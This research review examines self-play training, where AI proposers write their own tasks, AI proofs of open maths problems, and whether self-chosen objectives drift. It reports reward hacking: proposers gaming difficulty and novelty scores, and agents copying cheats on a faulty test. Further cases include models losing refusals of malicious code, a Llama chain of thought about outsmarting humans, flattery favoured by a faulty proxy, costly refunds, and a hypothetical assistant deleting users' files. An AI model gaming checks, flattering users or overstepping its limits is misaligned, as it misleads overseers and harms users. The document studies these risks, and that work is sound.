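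Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measure usefulness directly by rewarding the proposer for the solver's improvement on a set of hard problems. Copying a theorem would earn no reward unless it helped the solver improve, but measuring that improvement takes a lot of computation. When the *CompassPlay* researchers rebuilt this method, each step required 16 short training runs. Twenty steps took 109 processor-hours, more than the gradient method took for 200 steps.

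A proposer can also drift towards problems that are too easy. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Absolute Zero. Its proposer kept to simple programs, so the solver's success rate rose to nearly 100% within 200 steps. The proposer earns nothing when the solver always succeeds, but it loses a point for a faulty program, so a simple program that is sure to run may be the safer choice.

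To fix this, they trained four proposers and four solvers, and rewarded each proposer based on the failures of whichever solver it was paired with. Success rates then rose and fell as each side caught up with the other, and the problems became more complex. The average mathematics score was 38.2, compared with 34.1 for the single model. Each member of the group received as much training as the single model, so the group used far more training in total.

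### Problems that only look different

A proposer can also exploit its reward by repeating itself. Two projects studied this in R-Zero, which sets its answer key by majority vote. The majority can be wrong, so their results mix the effects of repetition with those of wrong answers.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's penalty for similar wording kept falling while the problems became more alike. For example, the proposer generated three slightly different wordings of a problem about how many ways the letters of "MATHEMATICS" can be arranged with no two vowels adjacent. It also reused a problem about remainders with new numbers.

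To measure this kind of repetition, the researchers had a language model write a short program to solve each problem, then compared the programs. A problem about chickens and rabbits can give almost the same program as one about cars and motorcycles. They also had GPT-4o compare each new problem with the three most similar earlier ones. In R-Zero, the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. GPT-4o was told to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same technique. This is a strict standard, so the trend is more informative than the level.

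R-Diverse remembers the problems from earlier rounds that passed its difficulty filter, and penalises new ones that resemble them:

penalty = ½ × (highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity − 0.25)

A negative bracket counts as zero. If a new problem has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest predecessor and an average similarity of 0.35 to the whole collection, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The reward for difficulty is at most 0.5, so this penalty removes at least half of it. The solver also practises on some old problems so that it doesn't forget them.

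With these changes, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. Over five rounds, R-Diverse raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 52.6. R-Zero had lost almost all its early gains by the fifth round, when it scored 42.9. R-Diverse reached 49.6 without the memory penalty, and 50.5 when it compared wording as before. The first round still accounted for 6.4 points of the full method's 10-point gain.

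In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) measured variety by topic, sorting about 12,500 existing problems into 128 groups by meaning and counting how many groups the proposer's problems fell into. The untrained model's problems fell into 89 groups and R-Zero's into 65. One group contained 951 of R-Zero's problems, mostly near-identical questions about dividing polynomials.

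Mishra's system, Prism, multiplies the reward for difficulty by a bonus for neglected groups:

bonus = 1 + 5 × exp(−n/n̄)

Here n is how often the proposer has recently used the group, and n̄ is the average over all groups. The proposer receives six times the basic reward for a problem in an unused group, about 2.8 times for one in a typical group, and only 1.25 times for one in a group used three times as often as average. Prism also starts each round's proposer from the latest solver. The problems in Prism fell into 107 groups.

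The effect on test scores is less certain. Prism scored 81.0 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and R-Zero scored 79.6. With 500 problems, a score near 80 has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the difference could be luck. Two of the four bonus strengths that Mishra tried did worse than R-Zero. The gains were larger on three other tests, at 3.4 to 4.0 points. Mishra says the R-Zero scores come from a new run under the same conditions. But five of the seven match those in the *R-Diverse* paper to two decimal places, so the systems may not have been trained side by side.

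In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler remedy that doesn't require measuring variety. They blocked a random part of the proposer's vocabulary and changed the selection with every batch, so that the proposer could not rely on a fixed template. Blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 39.4 to 43.8. A 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with 15% blocked but worse with 25%. In the unmodified system, almost all the loss of variety occurred between the first and second rounds, and standard measures did not detect it.

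Dineen and colleagues suggest that games avoid this problem because their rules make it difficult to create a hard position that isn't strategically demanding, whereas nothing guarantees that a question in ordinary language is truly difficult. That may explain part of the difference, but a verifier does not remove the problem. Lean checked every proof in Bailey and colleagues' experiments, and the proposer still found theorems that were hard for uninteresting reasons.

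### The human part

People supplied Self-Guided Self-Play with more than the proof checker. They chose the targets and wrote the Guide's scoring rules. To write the rules, they looked for flaws in the proposer's theorems from a long test run and told the Guide to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. Bailey and colleagues say the details of these instructions greatly affected what the proposer wrote. The copying in *CompassPlay* also stopped only after researchers noticed it and changed the reward.

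The results partly support the view that human tasks limit a learner. Training on the human targets alone stalled with about 40% of them unsolved, and adding self-written theorems took the solver further. Many targets were so hard that every attempt failed, which fits the argument that a learner runs short of intermediate problems, rather than that its tasks become too easy. People could have written useful lemmas for undergraduate mathematics, so the system saved them work they knew how to do.

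The results are evidence against the stronger claim that a learner should do without human tasks, because the self-written theorems helped only when the proposer worked towards targets that people had chosen. Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) use a similar design in *GASP*. They argue that not every hard problem is informative, and use real programming questions as "goalposts" for the proposer. Prism's 128 groups also come from existing problems, and Mishra acknowledges that they cannot represent types of problem outside that collection.

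None of these learners surpassed its designers, which matters most for the repairs. The researchers could tell that the long either-or theorems were useless because they understood the mathematics. If a system knew far more mathematics than they did, they could not easily tell whether a strange theorem was clutter or the first step towards an important proof. A rule that favours short, clearly relevant statements might then discard useful theorems. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide will be insufficient for the hardest problems, and suggest training it on which new theorems were quickly followed by a proof of the target. That would reduce the reliance on human taste, but it would also give the proposer a changing Guide to exploit.

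The number of new theorems a system proves is an incomplete measure of its progress. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) prove that the number of theorems a system can prove may grow exponentially if enough connections link easy theorems to harder ones. But they point out that many of these theorems could be closely related and unimportant, such as ever more complicated arithmetic. They propose also counting the theorems that lie within a few steps of those the system can already prove. A system that stayed in a single area could then score much lower than one that proved equally many theorems across several areas.

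Even difficulty is hard to define outside mathematics and programming. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) notes that a proposer without a clear measure of success cannot reliably estimate what the solver is ready to learn, and may alternate between trivial and impossible tasks.

In mathematics, at least, researchers could test a learner beyond its designers' abilities by giving it theorems that people can state but have not proved. Lean would check the final proof, and nobody would need to judge the theorems the system had practised on. These experiments instead targeted school, competition and undergraduate problems that people can already solve.

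## What AI has done with problems people posed

In 2026, AI companies gave their models thousands of problems that people could state but not solve, and the models solved hundreds of them. These results provide a test of the premise that people can supply only tasks that humans can solve.

### Posing, solving and checking

Some problems are easy to state and check but hard to solve. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to fill in but only seconds to check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives a harder example, which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. To check a proposed group, a computer looks up 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 friendships, which takes a moment. But no known method of finding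 such a group is much faster than trying every possible group of 300, and there are far too many to try.

P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, is the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Fortnow believes the answer is no. If he is right, people can write problems that no system, however intelligent, could always solve quickly, even though a computer could quickly check any answer.

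In mathematics, the answer is a proof, and software such as Lean can check it. A small part of Lean, the kernel, tests each step against basic rules of logic, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The kernel needs the whole argument but not the insight that led to it. The problem must also be written in Lean's language. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, wrote the Riemann hypothesis in that language while it was still unproved, so a computer could have checked a proof of it even though no person knew how to find one.

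### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given value. Riemann hypothesized that every zero is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2.

AI first made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to work on the hypothesis, and Claude failed but found a new, weaker result. In October, OpenAI released a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis.

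Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He chose which approaches to pursue, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. One part of the proof uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the length of the chain. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end, and that he has not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof.

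The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. Two independent tools first confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then checked the argument. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

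Riemann could state the problem without being able to solve it, and the people who certified the proof did not have to understand it. People also misjudged how hard the problem would be for AI. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. This supports the part of the repaired argument that says people may be bad at judging which problems suit a very capable learner, but they could still supply the problem without judging its difficulty correctly.

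### VP ≠ VNP

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed this problem in 1979. It compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern with many more products, and a 13-by-13 table has more than six billion of them.

There are shortcuts for the determinant that take a number of steps no larger than a fixed power of n, the number of rows. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that any calculation of the permanent by additions and multiplications needs at least this many steps for large n:

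2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

Here c is a fixed positive number and the logarithm is to base 2. The result settles the question because the power of n in the form on the right keeps growing and eventually exceeds any fixed power. It is 2c when n is 256 and 3c when n is about 134 million.

An internal Claude model found a proof of the 47-year-old hypothesis that VP ≠ VNP, and the main human contribution was posing the question. According to Computational Complexity, the proof splits the problem into two cases and uses an established type of argument for each, with almost none of the geometry that a long-running research programme had developed for the question. OpenAI released its own proof the same day. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers. No human mathematician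 had checked it when it came out, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that a basic theory in particle physics, pure Yang–Mills theory, exists, and described this as part of another Millennium problem. Lean accepted the proof. But the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that it establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly rules out. A learner rewarded by Lean could therefore earn full marks for proving something easier than its designers intended.

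### Four thousand open problems

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), it used a single prompt for most of them to tell the model to find a full solution even if the problem was "open". A typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

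Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of about 9%. Some results are partial progress, not complete solutions, and OpenAI left out results it did not consider significant, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports. OpenAI also withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error.

The results covered 90 entries on one list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. They included a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many practical problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, writes that she then spent several weeks doing almost nothing but trying to understand OpenAI's proof.

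The model left roughly nine in ten of the problems unsolved, so this list of human problems had not run out. But many of the rest may not be far beyond such models, since most got one attempt with a modest amount of computing. Aaronson noted that the release contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis or of P ≠ NP. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived six weeks later.

The 9% figure doesn't show whether the unsolved problems could teach the model anything, because it is a share of problems, while learning depends on the success rate for each one. If the model had a 9% chance of solving every problem on the list, eight attempts at a problem would include both successes and failures about 53% of the time, and the list would be excellent training material. If it would always solve the same 9% and never solve the others, it would learn nothing from the list under the usual training recipe.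 One attempt at each problem cannot distinguish between these cases, and the truth is probably somewhere in between.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish a list of the model's failures, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Outsiders could then try those problems again with other models or more computing. The article also reports that several mathematicians suspect the model wrote some of the problems it solved, because those problems were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. The suspicion does not apply to the famous problems, which were in print long before the model existed.

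People also keep posing new problems. dlscience (2026) released a dataset of 890 conjectures from mathematics papers that appeared between 2 February and 17 March 2026, or about 20 a day. At that rate, new conjectures would replace OpenAI's 4,000 problems in under seven months. Many of the conjectures are surely minor, and a conjecture in a paper is not yet a task that a computer can score. The research group Epoch AI maintains a set of unsolved problems, each with a program that checks proposed answers, and says that mathematicians need a lot of time to write both the problems and the programs. Programs that check answers may therefore be scarcer than new problems.

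Some problems that people pose can be finished, but their human origin isn't the reason. Computer scientists have spent decades looking for faster ways to multiply large tables of numbers. They measure a method by its exponent. An exponent of 2.5 means that multiplying two n-by-n tables takes a number of steps that grows roughly as n^2.5. According to Computational Complexity, Google DeepMind got the exponent down to 2.37117 in August and OpenAI got it down to 2.25 in October. In November, OpenAI proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic operations can do better, so the task of lowering the exponent is finished for any learner, however intelligent. Finding methods that are faster in practice is a separate problem that remains open.

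### Tests with a fixed set of questions

Fixed tests stop being useful much faster. Five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of primary-school mathematics problems, slightly below a group of children aged nine to twelve. By 2023, the same test was easy for OpenAI's best model, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. School competition problems came next. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI says it turned to open problems because its models' scores on its existing mathematics tests were no longer informative.

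Tests that were meant to last have followed the same course:

| Test | What it contains | Earlier best score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many academic fields | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% |
| Remote Labor Index | Real paid freelance projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |

Both of the later scores are Anthropic's results for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which used tools on the exam.

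Every question in Humanity's Last Exam was written by someone who already knew the answer, so at least one person could answer each of them. The exam quickly became less useful as a test, as we would expect from the argument about human tasks when the tasks are ones people can already do.

The Remote Labor Index also has a ceiling. A project counts as a success if the result is at least as good as a human professional's. A much better result earns no extra credit, so the index stops measuring improvement once a system reliably matches professionals. This limit comes from the scoring, not the projects. If evaluators instead compared two systems' work on the same projects, they could keep measuring improvement for as long as they could tell which work was better.

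### Who chooses the problems in AI research

An AI system could plausibly choose its own problems in AI research, and its choices would affect its successors. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company used "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a given task from start to finish, working from a high-level prompt and under human supervision.

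Someone therefore still gives Claude the task. If a researcher asks for a way to make training use less memory, Claude may decide which experiments to run, in what order, and when to give up on an idea. It sets itself many small tasks to complete the large one the researcher set. The 26% figure measures how much of the work Claude can complete, and a company could raise it to 100% with people still choosing every project.

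The start-up Axiom Math describes a similar arrangement, Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Its AI agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into 16 million lines of Lean. People had already chosen the theorems, but the agents found their own tasks within a loose structure the company gave them. Axiom's chief executive says that a human expert first taught the agents a sense of taste and that they later picked up more on their own. Lean can confirm the translation but not the agents' taste, so the claim about taste rests on the company's own impression.

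In a dialogue on his blog, Fortnow suggests that AI may soon also be able to come up with research questions and student projects. Mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its October release say in a statement reproduced by Aaronson that mathematicians must still be able to ask their own questions and pursue directions that no company has picked to show off an AI system.

### Where the check is missing

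People can state all of the following tasks, but they cannot check the answers equally well.

| Task | What can check an answer |
|---|---|
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Lean |
| Prove that P ≠ NP | Lean, if anyone finds a proof |
| Explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis so that mathematicians understand it | The mathematicians who read it |
| Protect a city from floods for the next 50 years | Fifty years of weather |
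| Choose a research question that will matter in 2050 | Researchers in 2050 |

Someone can request a flood plan in a few words, and engineers can offer many answers. But the real score isn't known for 50 years, and a bad plan may succeed only because no great storm comes. Nobody can try eight plans on the same city and compare them. A simulation would give quick scores, but an AI trained on it would also learn the simulation's mistakes.

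Research taste has the same difficulty. The blog post *Slopocalypse* complains that mathematicians give one another credit for solving known problems, when this is only a proxy for the new understanding that matters. It argues that OpenAI exploited this weakness in how the profession rewards work by solving hundreds of them at once. The criticism is harsh on results that many mathematicians find astonishing, but it identifies a real gap, since Lean can accept a proof that teaches people nothing and no program can yet measure how much a proof has taught them.

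In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt listed long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data among the obstacles to good mathematical research by AI (quoted in Willison, 2025). The proofs of 2026 show that AI can now carry out very long arguments when the reward is clear, but they are much weaker evidence about tasks where it is unclear. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Gains on the Remote Labor Index are some evidence that AI is also improving at work that only people can judge, though mostly on projects short enough to judge at once.

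The premise about human reach is close to true in these areas, because people cannot reliably score work they cannot evaluate. But letting the system set its own tasks would not solve this, because it would not know how the flood plan turned out either.

### From solving to learning

A model does not learn from proving a theorem in ordinary use, because its weights stay the same. Developers can train it on the proof afterwards, but the announcements of 2026 report proofs, not how much any model improved by practising on open problems. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclose little about the tasks they use in training. For the October release, OpenAI gave neither the model's name nor its prompts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the model's skill came from problems written by people and how much from those written by models.

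Learning from open problems would be slow in any case. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, eight attempts at each of 4,000 problems would take about 96,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. A program can play a game of Go in far less time, and every game has a winner. If the model never solves a problem, someone has to break the problem into steps before the model can learn anything from it.

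People know how to break a theorem into smaller steps when they already have a proof. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint" for the prime number theorem, a map of the smaller statements that lead to it and how they depend on one another. Software engineers with a few free hours on a weekend could pick one statement and prove it in Lean. But the prime number theorem had been proved long before, and anyone who writes the steps for an open problem is guessing at the proof.

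A program can sometimes produce easier versions of a problem. For example, the statement that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part greater than σ is a classical result for σ = 1 and the Riemann hypothesis for σ = 1/2. A program could write a thousand tasks of intermediate difficulty by changing σ. But nobody had proved the statement for any σ below 1 until OpenAI proved it for σ = 7/8. A learner given those thousand tasks in September would probably have failed all of them, because even the easiest required a historic breakthrough.

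The alternative is for the system to write the steps itself, as the proposer did for much easier theorems in Self-Guided Self-Play. The Riemann proof suggests that this can also work for the hardest problems. Its files average about 97 lines, and Claude must have written nearly all of them, since their total length probably exceeds all the Lean code people have ever written. Alpöge chose the direction, but he could not have listed the intermediate statements in advance because some of them depend on mathematics he had not mastered. Schaul's imagined system was also meant to find its own lemmas to prove this theorem, but without a person steering it.

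## Whether self-chosen objectives drift from what designers intended

Most of what people want from AI can't be checked as reliably as Lean checks proofs. Without such a check, a system that chooses its own training tasks might drift from what its designers intended. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this, and models trained on exercises they generated themselves have changed in worrying ways, but no experiment has yet isolated the choice of tasks as the cause.

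### Three kinds of drift

Imagine a programming assistant that writes its own exercises, along with tests for the answers, and trains on them. Its designers want it to write programs that work, to handle many kinds of job, and to ask before it deletes anyone's files. Its internal score is the share of exercises on which it passes the tests. Over a month, that score rises from 60% to 90%. Any of these changes could lie behind the rise (the numbers are invented):

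| What moved | How the score rose | What an outside check would find |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy's fit to the designers' aim | The assistant learned to guess which answers its tests expect | The share of its programs that work on new inputs fell from 58% to 45% |
| The range of tasks it practises | It wrote more and more exercises about sorting lists, which it does well | It now practises 3 kinds of job instead of 40 |
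| Its conduct outside training | It became a better programmer, and also learned to clear the folder before each exercise | It asks before deleting users' files half the time instead of nearly always |

The assistant that deletes files really has improved at programming. No exercise involved a file that mattered to anyone, so nothing in training discouraged deleting files carelessly. Better tests would expose the guessed answers, but not the narrow practice or the careless deletions.

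Earlier experiments produced the first two kinds of drift. Models rewarded for agreement came to agree on wrong answers, and proposers rewarded for difficulty wrote convoluted or repetitive problems.

A proxy can also stop matching what the designers need because their needs change, even if the system stays the same. Chen and colleagues describe a related failure called frame lock-in, in which a system keeps getting better at answering a question that is no longer worth asking. Its answers may be correct and its practice varied, but the score can't reveal the problem because it doesn't measure whether the question is still worth asking.

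### Why a closed system keeps its errors

If an agent cannot correct its own feedback, as Schaul points out, a closed system is stuck with any error in its proxy. Suppose a user shows an agent a bad business plan. A frank reply is worth 5 points to the designers, and the proxy scores it correctly. Flattery is worth only 3, but the proxy scores it 7, so training favours flattery. Even an agent that started out frank would learn to flatter as it explored, and more computing would speed this up. To find the mistake, the agent would need information from outside the proxy about what the designers want, which a closed system does not receive after the start.

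The argument shows that the error persists, not that it grows. An error does harm only when it changes which available option scores highest. If the proxy overrated every reply by 4 points, the agent would still make the right choice. An agent too weak to think of flattery would learn frankness from the same faulty proxy. A proxy can therefore work well for a long time and then fail once the agent searches well enough to find the options the proxy overrates.

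A closed system could detect that two of its own measures disagree, for instance if programs that pass its tests get poor marks from its reviewer. But it could not determine which measure was closer to what the designers want. This problem does not arise in Go, because winning under the rules is exactly what the designers want.

Even an accurate score does not determine what a trained agent will pursue. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish the designers' ideal objective, the explicit incentives they build into the algorithm, and the incentives the agent ends up with. The first two can differ. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever.

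Human evolution is one example of a gap between explicit incentives and an agent's own. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, and people acquired desires, such as hunger, that used to serve those ends. Their surroundings have since changed, while the desires have stayed much the same. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does, and birth control lets people have sex without reproducing.

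Ecoffet and colleagues do not think such a departure is always bad. If people had devoted themselves entirely to reproduction, there would have been little room for justice, creativity or deep thought. An agent might likewise depart from a crude score in a way its designers would welcome, but evolution's example does not show them how to bring this about. It mainly shows that they should judge an agent by their actual aim, since following the score closely may be a fault.

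### Steering and surprise

Designers want an open-ended system to surprise them, but a system that can surprise them is harder to steer. Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society where scientists study whatever interests them and share every result with one where a central agency decides what they study and who may see the results. The free society would probably discover more, but its discoveries might include better biological weapons. Nobody knows how to get most of the benefits of such freedom with little of the risk.

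Hughes and colleagues say that directing an AI system effectively towards any objective while keeping it open-ended is an open problem. Many open-ended systems have no well-defined objective that designers could adjust. This is a practical problem as well as a safety problem, because a system that explores all of mathematics or all proteins may end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance that once worked may stop working as the system changes, so designers would have to keep updating it.

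This tension is real, but a system can produce surprising results while pursuing the aim it was given. AlphaGo Zero found moves that no expert had taught it, but its aim was always to win. How far a system can drift depends on what it is allowed to choose. AlphaGo Zero chose only its moves, the Absolute Zero Reasoner also chose its exercises, and SPADE's proposer wrote its own scoring code. An agent that invented its own games and decided which were worth playing, as Schaul imagines, would control nearly everything that shapes it. Most of the theoretical worry is about agents of that kind, while the experiments so far have studied systems with much less freedom.

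### A worrying line from a Llama model

Zhao and colleagues reported several worrying chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) from the Llama model they trained with Absolute Zero. In one, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

The line is unpleasant, but it is very weak evidence that setting its own tasks changed the model's goals. It comes from a single model, and a few examples do not show how often such remarks occurred. To link the remarks to the training, researchers would have to count them before and after training, and in a copy of the model trained on human tasks. The proposer's instructions ask for hard puzzles, so talk of outsmarting people may just be an exaggerated way of following them. Llama had also learned from a large amount of human writing, which includes many depictions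 of boastful machines.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a position paper from November 2026, repeats the line in its discussion of trustworthiness. That discussion classifies risks and proposes remedies, such as penalising only the unsafe steps in a chain of reasoning and recording the source of all training data, but it doesn't measure the risks or test the remedies.

The paper comes closest to measuring trustworthiness in a test of AI judges. The researchers selected 150 cases in which an answer's length, formatting or tone might mislead a judge, and nine models chose the answer they preferred. Their average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, about what choosing at random between two answers would give. With a written scoring guide, it ranged from 64% to 84%. Each model was tested once, after training, so the results don't measure change during training, but they show how easily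 a system that relied on an AI judge could learn to write longer or more confident answers instead of better ones.

### Refusals before and after self-training

The most direct evidence comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They took four models that Zhao and colleagues had trained with Absolute Zero and compared each with its starting version. Both versions received the same harmful requests, worded plainly, with no tricks to get around a refusal. The first three columns show the share of responses that counted as safe, and the last shows the share of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

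| Model | HarmBench (400 requests) | HEx-PHI (300) | SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) | Malicious code refused (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Plain, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

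Every score fell. The smallest declines could be due to chance, since the difference between two scores on 400 requests has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The declines on SALAD-Bench, which has 21,000 requests, are far too large to be due to chance. The smaller coder model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code to refusing one.

Shao and colleagues also repeated the training on the two smaller models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout, even though the exercises the models wrote contained no openly unsafe material.

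This is good evidence that a model's conduct can worsen while it trains on its own exercises, but much weaker evidence that choosing the exercises caused this, because Shao and colleagues compared each model only with an earlier version of itself. Programming exercises always call for an answer, so training on thousands of them could weaken a habit of refusing, whoever wrote the exercises. Shao and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that ordinary further training can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it to. They suspect that safety training is often shallow because developers add it late.

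The starting models also gave unsafe responses to between 18% and 45% of the requests in the first three tests, so the results may not carry over to assistants with thorough safety training. Part of the decline on those tests may reflect greater competence. If a muddled reply to a harmful request counts as safe, a model that learns to answer clearly will score worse without being any more willing to help. Greater competence of this kind can't explain the malicious code results, which count refusals.

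Shao and colleagues found a similar change in SEAgent, which learns to use a computer through tasks based on its own recent failures. The share of test cases in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The share fell in one category, which involved tests meant to keep out automated programs.

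Another of their experiments suggests that such a change can occur without self-chosen tasks. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model worked through software problems, all chosen by people, and wrote down strategies for later use. Its weights stayed the same. With these notes, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, compared with 99.4% without them. This decline was much larger than in most of the tests of Absolute Zero.

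### Cheating that spreads without training

An agent's behavior can also change because of what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail, so an agent could pass it only by cheating. Agents were told not to write code just to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

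Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' programs, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When agents working alone read a single sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

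Catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked better, though mainly before a cheat had been accepted. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

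These agents did not train, let alone choose their own training tasks, so the experiments can't show that self-directed learning causes drift. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and four fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

The effect also faded in some settings. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where one planted cheater had started a wave of cheating on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

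The results matter because many self-directed systems keep successful attempts as examples or training data. If an automatic check accepted a cheat, the system might then repeat it, and the behaviour could outlast the conversation. According to Vaid, whether this would cause lasting misalignment is an open problem.

### Testing the proposed safeguards

Silver and Sutton would let users guide how a system selects and combines its rewards. This directly answers Schaul's argument, because users would keep providing information about what they want. But users' approval is also a proxy. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered how customers had rated it. It behaved well for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating that didn't account for the cost to the company, and began to associate refunds with success. By round 60, its unsafe responses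 had risen sharply. The mechanism is clear, but the size of the rise is uncertain because there were only ten test questions.

Silver and Sutton envision rewards based on more than ratings, and a reward that also measured the company's costs would discourage needless refunds. But someone would have to think to include those costs and every other harm that users don't notice.

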